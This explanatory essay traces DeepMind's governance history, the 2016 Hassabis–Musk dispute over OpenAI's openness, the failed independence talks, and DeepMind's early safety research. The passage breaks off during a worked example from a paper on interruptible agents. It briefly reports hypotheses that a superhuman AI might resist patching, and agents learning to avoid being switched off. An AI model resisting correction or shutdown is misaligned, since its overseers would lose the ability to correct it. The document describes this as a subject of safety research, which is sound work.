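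The last column may make the ban look slightly weaker than it was. A ban that works leaves little trace, because nobody proposes the projects it forbids, and no military project by DeepMind is known from 2014 to 2017. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a Bloomberg report that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google's own process can evidently stop a military project, but nothing in the report connects that review to the 2014 terms.

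In practice, the founders' best way to enforce the terms was probably to threaten to leave. Hodson found that many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would have gained little from owning DeepMind if its researchers had followed him to Facebook or Apple. But the threat could work only if the founders were willing to leave, and Google could counter it by paying people to stay.

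The founders deserve credit for getting such terms. As Afflictor remarked of the sale, acquisitions don't often lead the buyer to set up an ethics board, and this one came a year before the Puerto Rico conference made AI risk a respectable subject. The founders had other reasons to prefer Google, but they appear to have turned down a larger offer from Facebook partly to get the terms, which is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement would be. They had few examples to copy, and they were asking one of the world's richest companies to limit its use of something it had just bought.

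Hassabis later lost faith in the method. In an essay for Transformer, Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's good intentions. He decided instead to build real trust with Google, so that he would have a seat "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner asks what Hassabis has achieved with that seat, since he held it through every contract Turner objects to. Hassabis may have softened decisions that outsiders never heard about. But this influence depends on his judgement and position, and it gives nobody else a way to object if he agrees with Google.

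## Why did Hassabis call OpenAI's openness dangerous?

Hassabis hoped that one team of the best researchers would build AGI, with no rivals to hurry it. OpenAI, which Musk, the start-up investor Sam Altman and others announced on 11 December 2015, was a rival from the start and promised to share its work with everyone. Three weeks later Hassabis told Musk by email that this openness could make the world less safe. He linked to an essay which argued that a careless group could use whatever a careful one published. OpenAI's founders privately accepted part of this argument, but they also feared that his alternative would give one company, and perhaps one man, control of AGI.

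### One team with no competitors

A *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography quotes a passage in which he writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the wartime camp in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who trains in secret to save humanity from aliens. Hassabis identified strongly with the boy. The idea of a secluded team sometimes came up in conversation.

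A singleton is attractive because a team without rivals can stop whenever a test goes badly and lose only time. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a more competitive version of the plan. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, he said that Hassabis meant to use Google's resources to reach AGI first and then use the lead to make it safe. Kokotajlo relied at least partly on emails by Hassabis's rivals, so Mallaby is the better source for what Hassabis wanted. But a lab that needs a lead has to race until it has one, so Kokotajlo's version fits DeepMind's behavior better.

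AI research was already divided before OpenAI was founded. Facebook had opened an AI lab in 2013, and Google, which owned DeepMind, had a second lab, Google Brain, whose staff competed with DeepMind's. Hassabis had little chance of getting all AI researchers onto one team if Google couldn't do so with its own. Mallaby calls OpenAI's founding "the Fall" for believers in the singleton, which overstates how united the field had been.

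### A rival in the planning

Altman proposed the new lab to Musk on 25 May 2015, in the first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "someone other than Google" should do it first. He too had the Manhattan Project in mind. He suggested that a non-profit hold the technology for the world and that the researchers earn roughly what a start-up might pay them. A month later he defined the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

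Musk sent that reply on 24 June, seven weeks before he hosted DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was furious because Musk and Hoffman had come as invited guests, listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross" him. The emails strengthen the complaint in one respect, because Musk was already planning a competitor when he met the board, which is worse than having the idea afterwards. But this also means he can't have got the idea from the meeting, and nothing in the founders' published emails from 2015 shows them using what DeepMind told them there.

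The two labs were soon competing for staff. On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" and was "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main conference. OpenAI had offered its founding team salaries of $175,000. The day after the launch, it raised each by $100,000 and asked the researchers to promise to ignore other offers. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said that Hassabis, Page and Brin did everything they could to keep Sutskever at Google, and that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left.

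Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind was "super chill" about OpenAI because DeepMind was so far ahead. He also said the company had tried hard to keep Sutskever. Hassabis was probably not afraid of losing to OpenAI in 2015, but he was angry about how it had started, and he could see that researchers who went there would never join the single team he had in mind.

### The email of 2 January 2016

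When OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, it blacked out the sender's name. The version used as evidence in Musk's lawsuit shows the name, and Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces the text.

In interviews, Musk and Altman had been praising open source, the practice of publishing software for anyone to use and change. Hassabis wrote to Musk that he presumed Musk realised this was "not some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous and in fact may increase the risk to the world". He linked to a blog post for the more obvious points, mentioned "other important considerations" without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

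Hassabis's email to Musk is much blunter than anything he said in public at the time, including at Oxford seven weeks later. It also shows that he followed the risk community's debates closely, since the post he sent Musk was 16 days old. The post, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), was by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, had many readers in that community.

### Alexander's argument

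The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's founders whether open AI would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor more reliably than a single all-powerful AI. Alexander thought misuse was the wrong danger to start with. He wrote that if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, that would be better than people had any right to expect.

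He replaced Dr. Evil with two other builders. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral has no wicked plans, but he doesn't worry about this risk and wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will see the danger and join him, giving him an advantage.

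A little notation makes the role of publishing clearer. Let $L$ be Dr. Good's lead in basic research and $S$ the extra time he needs for safety work. He finishes before Dr. Amoral only if

$$L > S$$

With a three-year lead and two years of testing, Dr. Good finishes a year ahead of Dr. Amoral. If he publishes his research as he goes, Dr. Amoral can copy it, so Dr. Good's lead $L$ falls to nearly zero and he loses for any realistic testing time $S$. Alexander concluded that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

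The argument also assumes that AI will improve suddenly, in a "hard takeoff", and that it will be hard to control. If machines improve slowly, people have time to adjust many roughly equal AIs until they behave well. Alexander thought a sudden jump was plausible because evolution needed about twenty million years to get from cows to people with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. A program as clever as a cow might similarly need only more computing power to overtake people. Control would be hard because a machine cleverer than its makers might resist being patched, whereas Google can patch its maps when they send a driver towards a cliff. Tests on a cow-level program also wouldn't show how it would behave once it was superhuman.

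The case for openness therefore changes a good deal with the kind of world one expects:

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness stops one owner from gaining too much power | More groups can find mistakes, but careless groups can copy the work too |
| **Hard takeoff** | A malicious user could overpower everyone, so publishing is unwise | The least careful builder releases a machine that nobody can correct |

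Alexander argued three of these cases. The entry for a slow takeoff with hard control extends his reasoning, because he didn't treat that case separately. Even in the case most favourable to OpenAI, he thought the benefit was small, because governments break up monopolies and competitors copy successful software. He compared OpenAI to people who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, and so mail every household instructions for building a bomb that tends to blow up half the world by accident.

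The evolutionary argument is the weakest part. More computing power has made AI much more capable since 2015, but each increase cost a lot of money, and the gains came over years and at several companies. That looks more like the slow case so far, though a jump could still come later. The need for computers also limits who can be Dr. Amoral, because anyone who downloads the research still needs machines to run it. In 2016 few organisations were better placed than Google to exploit OpenAI's papers.

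Hassabis may not have noticed how much the end of the essay worked against him. Alexander had got the impression from talking to people in the field that several teams led by "various Dr. Amorals" were already rushing ahead. He wondered whether OpenAI was an "act of desperation" by a Dr. Good who needed a risky strategy to catch up. He didn't name DeepMind, but it was among the leaders of the field, and a reader who distrusted it could easily have taken Hassabis for one of the Dr. Amorals.

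### "Yup"

Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, within minutes. Sutskever fairly summarised the essay as arguing that if a hard takeoff happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He did not dispute this. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", but he thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, 59 minutes after Hassabis had written to him. The published thread contains no reply to Hassabis.

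Sutskever conceded more than OpenAI was telling the public. Altman had assured Levy that all the lab's work would be available to everyone, but in private the founders had always expected exceptions. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. TechYes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* describes another exhibit, in which he called a proposed safety board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. By March 2016 Brockman was ready to tell *Wired*'s fact checker that giving research away might not be best in the long run.

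The two sides largely agreed that some research should eventually stay secret, but disagreed about when. Sutskever's answer has a serious gap, because it works only if the lab can tell that AGI is getting close. The last paper before a hard takeoff might look as harmless as the one before it, and nobody can take back a paper once it is out. His reason for staying open until then, that openness attracted staff, had nothing to do with safety.

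Hassabis's position also had a weakness. He was telling audiences that human-level AGI was decades away, and if he was right, a paper published in 2016 would give a careless builder little useful help. Musk's shorter forecast weakened his case for openness. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and anyone who believed that had reason to stop publishing at once.

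The exchange later embarrassed Musk. When he sued OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it had become a closed company serving Microsoft, OpenAI published the emails in reply. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) noted that he had approved of not always sharing the science. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

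### "One mind to rule the world"

Musk objected mainly to what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", not to its approach to publishing. On 22 February 2016, he wrote to Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news because of that philosophy. He had told Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good".

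This argument is serious because whoever controls the only superintelligence has more power than any government, and nobody outside the project can correct a mistake or remove the people in charge. The singleton is safe only if those people are careful, stay careful and want what everyone else wants, and outsiders can't check any of this in advance. If there are many AIs of similar strength, people don't have to trust any single builder that much. Google owned DeepMind, and Page had called Musk a specieist for putting people ahead of machines. If Musk understood Page correctly, the leading team belonged to someone very like Dr. Amoral, however careful Hassabis was.

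Alexander dealt with this danger too lightly. He asked whether Page would be a worse ruler than existing politicians, and decided that a Google takeover was nowhere near as bad as extinction. That ranking is reasonable, but it assumes that Google would stay in control of its AI, which he doubted elsewhere in the essay. His better reply was that rival AIs can restrain each other only if none of them suddenly gets far ahead.

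The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from a quarrel inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, in autumn 2017 Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company. In September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They said it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk called their message "the final straw", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Sutskever and Brockman objected to either man having that kind of control, while Musk apparently objected only to Hassabis having it.

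Musk's personal view of Hassabis came out at the trial. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" and was "very consistent and fixated". He recalled that Musk's first question at a dinner about AI was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was president of the company Musk was suing, so he had an interest in making Musk look obsessive, but the emails support his account. Musk wrote in a 2016 email that a dinner with Hassabis had been "extremely alarming", as quoted in AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a report by The Verge. He said DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI played the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies chase toys.

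On 16 February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk who advised OpenAI, wrote to him that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She called slowing Hassabis "the only non-negotiable net good action" she could see. Musk doubted he could do this "in a meaningful way" and suggested they talk by phone. That December he told OpenAI's leaders that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis".

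The writers didn't expect outsiders to read these messages, so they are good evidence that the fear was real, but they are poor evidence about Hassabis. In the published messages, nobody cites anything he had said or done to suggest that he wanted to rule anyone, and Musk offered his work on a video game called *Evil Genius* as proof that he was an evil genius. Zilis also passed on rumours, some from Altman, that DeepMind staff met in a London café without their phones so that they could talk away from Hassabis, but this was gossip from a competitor. Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, thinks he sincerely cares about safety.

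The case against a singleton applies even if Hassabis is a decent man, because a decent person with that much power could still be wrong, or lose his job to somebody worse. Hassabis is known to have imagined how one team would build AGI, but none of these sources records him explaining in 2015 or 2016 who would decide what to do with it afterwards.

### Self-interest on both sides

In the inequality above, only the lab that is ahead has a lead to protect, so secrecy favoured DeepMind. An appeal to safety was a convenient way to ask a new competitor to stop giving away what DeepMind's staff were working on. Google also had a commercial interest. According to AIChief, Brockman told Musk a few months after the email that Google's "policy people" wanted to talk. They feared OpenAI would persuade the public that any closed AI was wrong. DeepMind was about to publish the methods behind AlphaGo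 in the journal *Nature*, so it evidently didn't think all openness was dangerous.

The worry about careless builders was still justified, whoever benefited from the argument. The best evidence that Hassabis wasn't simply inventing an excuse is Sutskever's concession, since a rival with every reason to dismiss the email found its logic good enough to plan around. Hassabis left out that OpenAI would have shortened DeepMind's lead even if it had never published a word, because a second well-funded lab hires researchers, makes its own discoveries and gives everyone a reason to hurry. That was arguably the larger threat to his single team, but telling Musk not to compete would have sounded much more selfish than telling him not to publish.

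The same criticism applies to OpenAI's founders. They said they wanted to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but they set out to build "the first general AI" themselves, so they were part of the race from the beginning. Mallaby called the result "a competitive safety thing" in his interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Each new lab claimed it would be safer than the last, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic for the same reason.

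OpenAI had a modest effect on the race at first. By Mallaby's account, DeepMind stayed calm until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The reviewer of his book writes that OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. After ChatGPT came out, Mallaby concludes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told him that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn" and that this was wartime.

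Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race would have come anyway. His reviewer disagrees, pointing out that hostile countries have managed to agree on limiting nuclear weapons. Facebook and Google Brain would probably have competed with DeepMind in any case, so OpenAI is better described as having made the race faster and harder to stop than as having caused it. OpenAI did reduce the concentration of power its founders feared, since Google no longer had the field to itself, but it gave up much of its openness. Musk, who had warned against control by a big corporation, has since merged his own AI company into a conglomerate worth more than a trillion dollars.

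In 2016, neither side had an answer to the other's main fear. Openness did nothing to slow a careless developer, and outsiders had no protection from the people running a single secret team. Hassabis could have weakened the charge of dictatorship considerably by putting any AGI that DeepMind built under a body that neither he nor Google controlled.

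## Why did DeepMind seek independence from Google, and why did it fail?

From 2015 to 2021, DeepMind's founders tried to put their future AGI under a body that Google would not control. Google was the first to suggest a looser relationship, and at one point it agreed in outline to fund an independent DeepMind. The founders also planned to raise $5 billion and leave. Both plans failed, mainly because Google already owned the company, its research and its contracts with staff. Hassabis has since decided that this was the wrong way to pursue safety.

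Mallaby gives the fullest account, under the name Project Mario, and draws largely on people who took part. The best source to check him against is Parmy Olson, who broke the news of the talks in The Wall Street Journal in 2021 and then wrote *Supremacy*, a book about Hassabis and Altman. They agree on the outline, but both probably heard more from DeepMind's side than from Google's, so Google's reasons are the least documented part of the story.

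### An offer from Google

In 2015 Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Some of its more speculative projects became separate businesses within the group, such as Verily in life sciences and Waymo in self-driving cars. Olson told the podcast Keen On America that DeepMind's founders heard DeepMind could do the same. Mallaby also says that Google suggested a semi-independent DeepMind that year, so in both accounts the idea came from Google rather than the founders.

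The offer came at a convenient time for them. The safety board met only once, at SpaceX. Olson goes further, saying the ethics board Google promised at the sale "never actually happened", which contradicts what Hassabis told reporters in January 2016.

Alphabet would normally have kept control of a company like Waymo, because it could appoint most of the directors. DeepMind's founders wanted a board on which Alphabet would hold a minority of the seats. The proposed 3-3-3 board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three outsiders.

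### Nine votes

If such a board decides by simple majority, a motion needs five votes. The outsiders' power then depends on whether the other two groups agree:

| DeepMind's three | Alphabet's three | Outsiders needed to pass the motion |
|---|---|---|
| For | Against | Two |
| Against | For | Two |
| For | For | None |
| Against | Against | The motion fails even with all three |

If DeepMind wanted to spend a year testing a system that Alphabet wanted to sell immediately, whichever side persuaded two of the three outsiders would win. This would have been a large concession by Google, which as sole owner didn't have to persuade anybody. The founders would have gained power, because a wholly owned subsidiary can't count on having three votes out of nine. They would also have accepted the risk that Alphabet and two outsiders could overrule them.

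But if a rival had been catching up and DeepMind and Alphabet had both wanted to release the system early, they would have won by six votes to three, however alarmed the outsiders were. The board could have constrained either company only when the two disagreed. The risk community worried at least as much about both companies wanting to hurry as about cases where they disagreed.

The balance could have changed if Alphabet chose the outsiders, because it would then in effect have had six votes. It could also have depended on funding, because a board that voted for a year of testing couldn't make Google keep paying the researchers and supplying their computers unless Google had already committed the funds.

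In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. A term sheet usually doesn't oblige either side to complete the deal.

### Pichai's objections

In November 2016 Sundar Pichai objected. He had become Google's chief executive the year before, when Page moved up to run Alphabet. According to Olson, Page had a "very special bond" with Hassabis and gave DeepMind a lot of freedom because he trusted Hassabis. Pichai ran the business that would depend on DeepMind's inventions.

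Google's main argument was that AI was central to its business. Waymo could become independent without affecting the search engine, but DeepMind worked on the technology that Google expected to put into everything. *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis's 2023 announcement of the merger with Google Brain, dates Google's life as "an AI-first company" to 2016, the year of the term sheet, and lists Search, YouTube, Gmail and Google's phone cameras among the products AI had improved. A chief executive who believed this could hardly give other people six of the nine votes on the future of AI. The argument still holds. In August 2026 Hassabis himself called his lab "the AI engine room of Google".

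Google also argued that outside directors have their own incentives. It had recent evidence, because two of the outsiders at the SpaceX meeting, Musk and Hoffman, were backing a competing lab within four months. Candidates without an AI company could also have conflicts. Olson reports that the founders later approached Al Gore, the former US vice-president, who was then on Apple's board.

An independent director also shares the blame if a powerful system does harm but gets little of the profit if it succeeds, and so has a reason to be more cautious than Google would like. For the risk community, that bias toward caution would have been the reason to have outsiders. If incentives disqualify people from judging a dangerous technology, they surely also disqualify executives whose pay depends on selling it. Google's objection was a good reason to choose the outsiders carefully, with rules on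 conflicts of interest, but a weaker reason to exclude them altogether.

### The plan to leave

The founders responded to Pichai's objections with a plan to raise $5 billion and leave Google. At the Asilomar conference in January 2017, Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it, although Hassabis, by Mallaby's account, had accused him of a double-cross about a year earlier. Hassabis then left the conference early to see Pichai.

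Once Hoffman had pledged $1 billion, the founders were no longer bluffing about money. DeepMind lost £477 million, or around $660 million, in 2019, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted about a year and a half, and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. The lab was smaller in 2017, so the money would have gone further at first, but the cost of training leading AI systems then rose enormously. OpenAI, which started as a non-profit with rich donors, soon set up a for-profit company and took Microsoft's money. An independent DeepMind could easily have ended up looking for another large corporate backer too.

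The main obstacle, though, was Google's ownership of DeepMind rather than money. Google had bought DeepMind outright, so it owned the software, the patents and the unpublished research, as well as the company that employed the staff. If the founders had resigned to start a new lab, they would have had plenty of money but no code, and each researcher would have had to resign separately to join them. Employment contracts of this kind commonly set long notice periods and restrict work for competitors. Google could have enforced any such terms or paid people more to stay.

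Owning DeepMind didn't fully protect Google if the founders left. DeepMind had published much of its best work, including the methods behind AlphaGo, so people who knew how to build such systems could have rebuilt them. Hodson's reporting on the staff's loyalty to Hassabis suggests that many would have followed him. A walkout would have hurt Google badly, but it would also have set the founders back years while OpenAI and others moved ahead. It would have added another competitor to a race that Hassabis had just told the Asilomar audience he feared.

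OpenAI's staff later made a credible threat to leave their company. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of them threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and already had rights to OpenAI's technology, so they could have carried on with much the same work. DeepMind's founders had no other company with rights to their technology to turn to, because it belonged to Google, the company they wanted to leave.

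### The global interest company

By June 2017 the founders were again planning a separation with Google's consent. That month they told their staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company". Olson is probably describing the same occasion when she says that the founders flew the entire staff to Scotland for a retreat and announced there that DeepMind would be a separate organisation. In the podcast she calls it a "general interest corporation". The two names have the same initials, so one of them is probably a slip.

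The new company would have had its own board of senior former politicians. Besides Gore, the founders approached Barack Obama, who had left the White House that January. According to Olson, Google signed a term sheet promising $15 billion over ten years, "as a kind of endowment". She doesn't date this document, which may be a later version of the 2016 term sheet or a separate one. Mallaby's story of Pichai's objections fits either possibility, since Google could have hesitated in 2016, agreed afterwards and changed its mind again.

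The endowment would have fixed the weakness in the 3-3-3 plan. It was $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019, and Google couldn't have used the budget to punish a board that voted against its wishes if it had bound itself to pay. In *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, Olson compares the proposed body to a non-governmental organisation. Many British non-profits are companies without shareholders. If DeepMind had taken that form, Google could have been its largest funder without owning it or being able to replace its directors.

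It is less clear how the directors would have voted. A board made up entirely of outsiders could have stopped DeepMind and Google even when they agreed, which the 3-3-3 board couldn't. But former heads of government know little about reinforcement learning, and would have relied on Hassabis and his colleagues to tell them when a system was dangerous. That would have left much of the power with the people the board was meant to oversee.

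The talks went on for almost four more years. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a non-profit legal structure and a partial spin-out among the options DeepMind's leaders proposed, so by the end they were apparently willing to accept less than full separation. Google replied that a non-profit structure made no sense after all the money it had spent on the lab.

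Hassabis told the staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Olson, who reported this in a newspaper that May, assumes that the decision was Pichai's but doesn't know. She says the vast majority of the staff were very disappointed. Google's own review council was to oversee the lab's future work. DeepMind said publicly that it had "explored different structures" over the years and was happy to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

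### What the founders wanted

The founders said they wanted independence for safety reasons. They told both their staff and Google that no single corporation should control AGI. People who start a company usually dislike answering to an owner, so they might have wanted independence even if their product posed no danger. But the structure they chose suggests that safety was part of the motive, because it included a board of well-known politicians from outside the company who could overrule them. Founders who only wanted to be left alone would have asked for a bigger budget and fewer meetings with Google.

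This is decent but limited evidence that safety mattered to them. The founders had already sold control in 2014, so any of these boards would have taken more control from Google than from them. The staff also "loved" the idea, according to Olson. OpenAI was telling the same researchers that a non-profit was a safer home for AGI, so becoming a global interest company would have helped DeepMind recruit.

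DeepMind sought independence partly to secure money for research. Google was pressing the lab to make itself useful, and had it working on phone batteries and the energy used in data centres. A ten-year endowment would have freed it from this. Personal wealth explains little of the founders' wish to leave, because a company without shareholders would have given them nothing to sell. They would have done better financially by staying at Google and bargaining for shares.

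That freedom probably mattered most to Hassabis. The *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography says he identifies as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake. According to Olson, he told his engineers that they would measure success by winning two or three Nobel Prizes in ten years. Independence would have served this ambition only if others paid and handled the politics. He could reasonably have wanted the endowment but dreaded walking out, because leaving with $5 billion meant raising money again, which he had been glad to stop doing in 2014, and probably years of dispute with Google over staff and patents.

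Suleyman cared more about governance, especially boards and their powers. He had pressed Google hardest for an ethics board, though his treatment of the health panel suggests he was not a purist. Hassabis had more leverage because he was the person Google most needed to keep, and he used some of it. He cut short a conference to see Pichai and committed himself in front of his whole staff, which made failure embarrassing.

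The project then lost its strongest supporters. In 2019 DeepMind removed Suleyman from his management post, and he moved to a vice-presidency at Google. Page stopped running Alphabet that December, so Hassabis no longer had a friend running the company. The negotiations continued for more than a year after both departures, so Hassabis hadn't simply been humouring Suleyman. But when Google refused, he stayed. A few months earlier, DeepMind had made its breakthrough with AlphaFold, the protein program for which he later won his Nobel Prize. He was already doing the science he wanted under Google's ownership, and resigning over governance would have meant giving it up.

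### "Safety isn't about governance structures"

Hassabis later told Mallaby, "Safety isn't about governance structures." By then he preferred personal influence, the seat "at the table" that Turner later questioned.

There is some truth to this. Hassabis had tried several forms of formal oversight, and Google had outlasted them all. OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, but he was reinstated within a week. Formal powers do little when staff and funders oppose the people who hold them. Hassabis's influence also grew for a while after he gave up on independence. Google put him in charge of its merged AI labs in 2023, and late in 2024 former executives told Olson that he might become Google's next chief executive.

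Project Mario's failure is poor evidence against governance structures, because DeepMind never got one. The founders negotiated for a board with real votes and secure funding, and Google declined to create it. They learned that an owner won't readily give up control of something valuable, which is a reason to settle the terms before selling.

Hassabis doesn't seem to reject formal rules in general, either. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes a standards body he proposed in July 2026 that would cover every company building the most advanced models. He may object only to a structure that binds one company but not its rivals, which would fit what he said at Asilomar about racing.

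On 5 August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which he wrote with Pichai, presented the move as a way to increase his influence. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai said they had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis would advise the lab's leaders, work with Pichai on global questions, and spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

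Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He now oversees the Gemini models and frontier research, and nobody has the title of chief executive. The chair of an independent company leads a board that can dismiss its managers, but the memos give Hassabis no such power and use the word "advise" for his work with the lab.

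In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three employees, all engineers, said that losing Hassabis as chief executive without a replacement meant Google was partly absorbing DeepMind. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed that power was shifting to California, and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

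The change may have been less abrupt than it looked. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases. Google was also months late with its main new model and losing researchers to rivals, so it had commercial reasons to want a different manager. It didn't give the delays as a reason for the change, though. Hassabis may well have wanted to go. He can still talk to Pichai whenever he likes, and may have more time to persuade governments.

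Becoming an adviser was a considerable step down for someone who had chosen influence over formal control. An adviser has to convince someone else to delay a release, which the person running the lab can do on his own authority. Axios notes that many people had seen Hassabis as a good steward of powerful AI. Unlike a seat on a 3-3-3 board, that kind of trust doesn't pass to the next person who holds the job.

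On the same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was leaving to found a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Nolan reports that Alphabet is investing in the new company and will supply computing power. Dean said that being outside a public company would let his team make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted similar freedom from Google, but Dean was starting a new company with a few colleagues, and Google kept Gemini.

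## What safety research had DeepMind done by the end of 2017?

By the end of 2017 DeepMind had a technical safety team under Legg. Its researchers had proved that some learning algorithms don't learn to resist being switched off, trained agents using people's judgements instead of a score, and published a set of safety tests on which two leading algorithms mostly did badly. They were working on the risk community's questions, and several came from that community. Their experiments were very small, though, using simulated robots, old video games and grids of at most a hundred squares. Hassabis publicised some of the work but didn't write any of the main papers.

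### The safety team

It is unclear when DeepMind's AI safety team began. It can hardly have existed from the company's founding, when there were only a handful of staff, although TIME says Legg has led it since then. Business Insider couldn't establish a start date when it reported that DeepMind had hired three researchers, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, into the team. The three probably arrived in the second half of 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute had hired Leike by that summer, and the Asilomar programme of January 2017 lists him under both the institute and DeepMind.

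Krakovna and Leike came from the risk community's institutes, and Leike had also written a paper with two MIRI researchers. Ortega had a more ordinary scientific career. He had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and physics to decision-making.

Several members were also connected to Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor. Hutter had defined AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and plans perfectly within them. No real computer could run it, but researchers can use it to prove things about very intelligent machines. Leike wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI. Tom Everitt, who worked at both DeepMind and the Australian National University, had written papers with Hutter, as had Laurent Orseau, who was at DeepMind by early 2015. These researchers had studied superintelligent agents mathematically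 for years, and some would have done so even if nobody had feared human extinction.

DeepMind's closest outside partner was the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute reported that in 2016 researchers from the two organisations met weekly and held monthly seminars on technical safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and Owain Evans of the institute led a discussion of a paper from Stuart Russell's group on machines that learn what a person wants by cooperating with that person. Orseau told the University of Oxford that the collaboration was "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". MIRI had already been working on AI safety for years, but joint work between a leading AI company and Bostrom's institute was new.

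Legg did far more safety research than Hassabis. He led the team and was an author of two of the three papers described below. He also spent much of his time on hiring, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, so the founder who feared AGI most had a large say in who joined the company. Hassabis wasn't an author of any of the three papers, though he pinned a tweet about the first to the top of his Twitter profile, as Legg did, and presumably approved the team's budget. Being busy doesn't fully explain his absence, because he was a co-author of several of DeepMind's papers on making agents more capable in these years.

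### An off switch that doesn't teach the wrong lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how an off switch can change what a machine learns. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or go out and carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in matters more, so the robot's designers give it a larger reward for that job. But it often rains, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was also affiliated with MIRI.

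As an illustration, suppose the robot earns 1 for work outdoors, 0.6 for work indoors and nothing when the operator stops it, which happens on half its trips outside. Ignoring the time it takes to walk out, the average rewards are:

$$\text{outdoors: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0=0.5 \qquad \text{indoors: } 0.6$$

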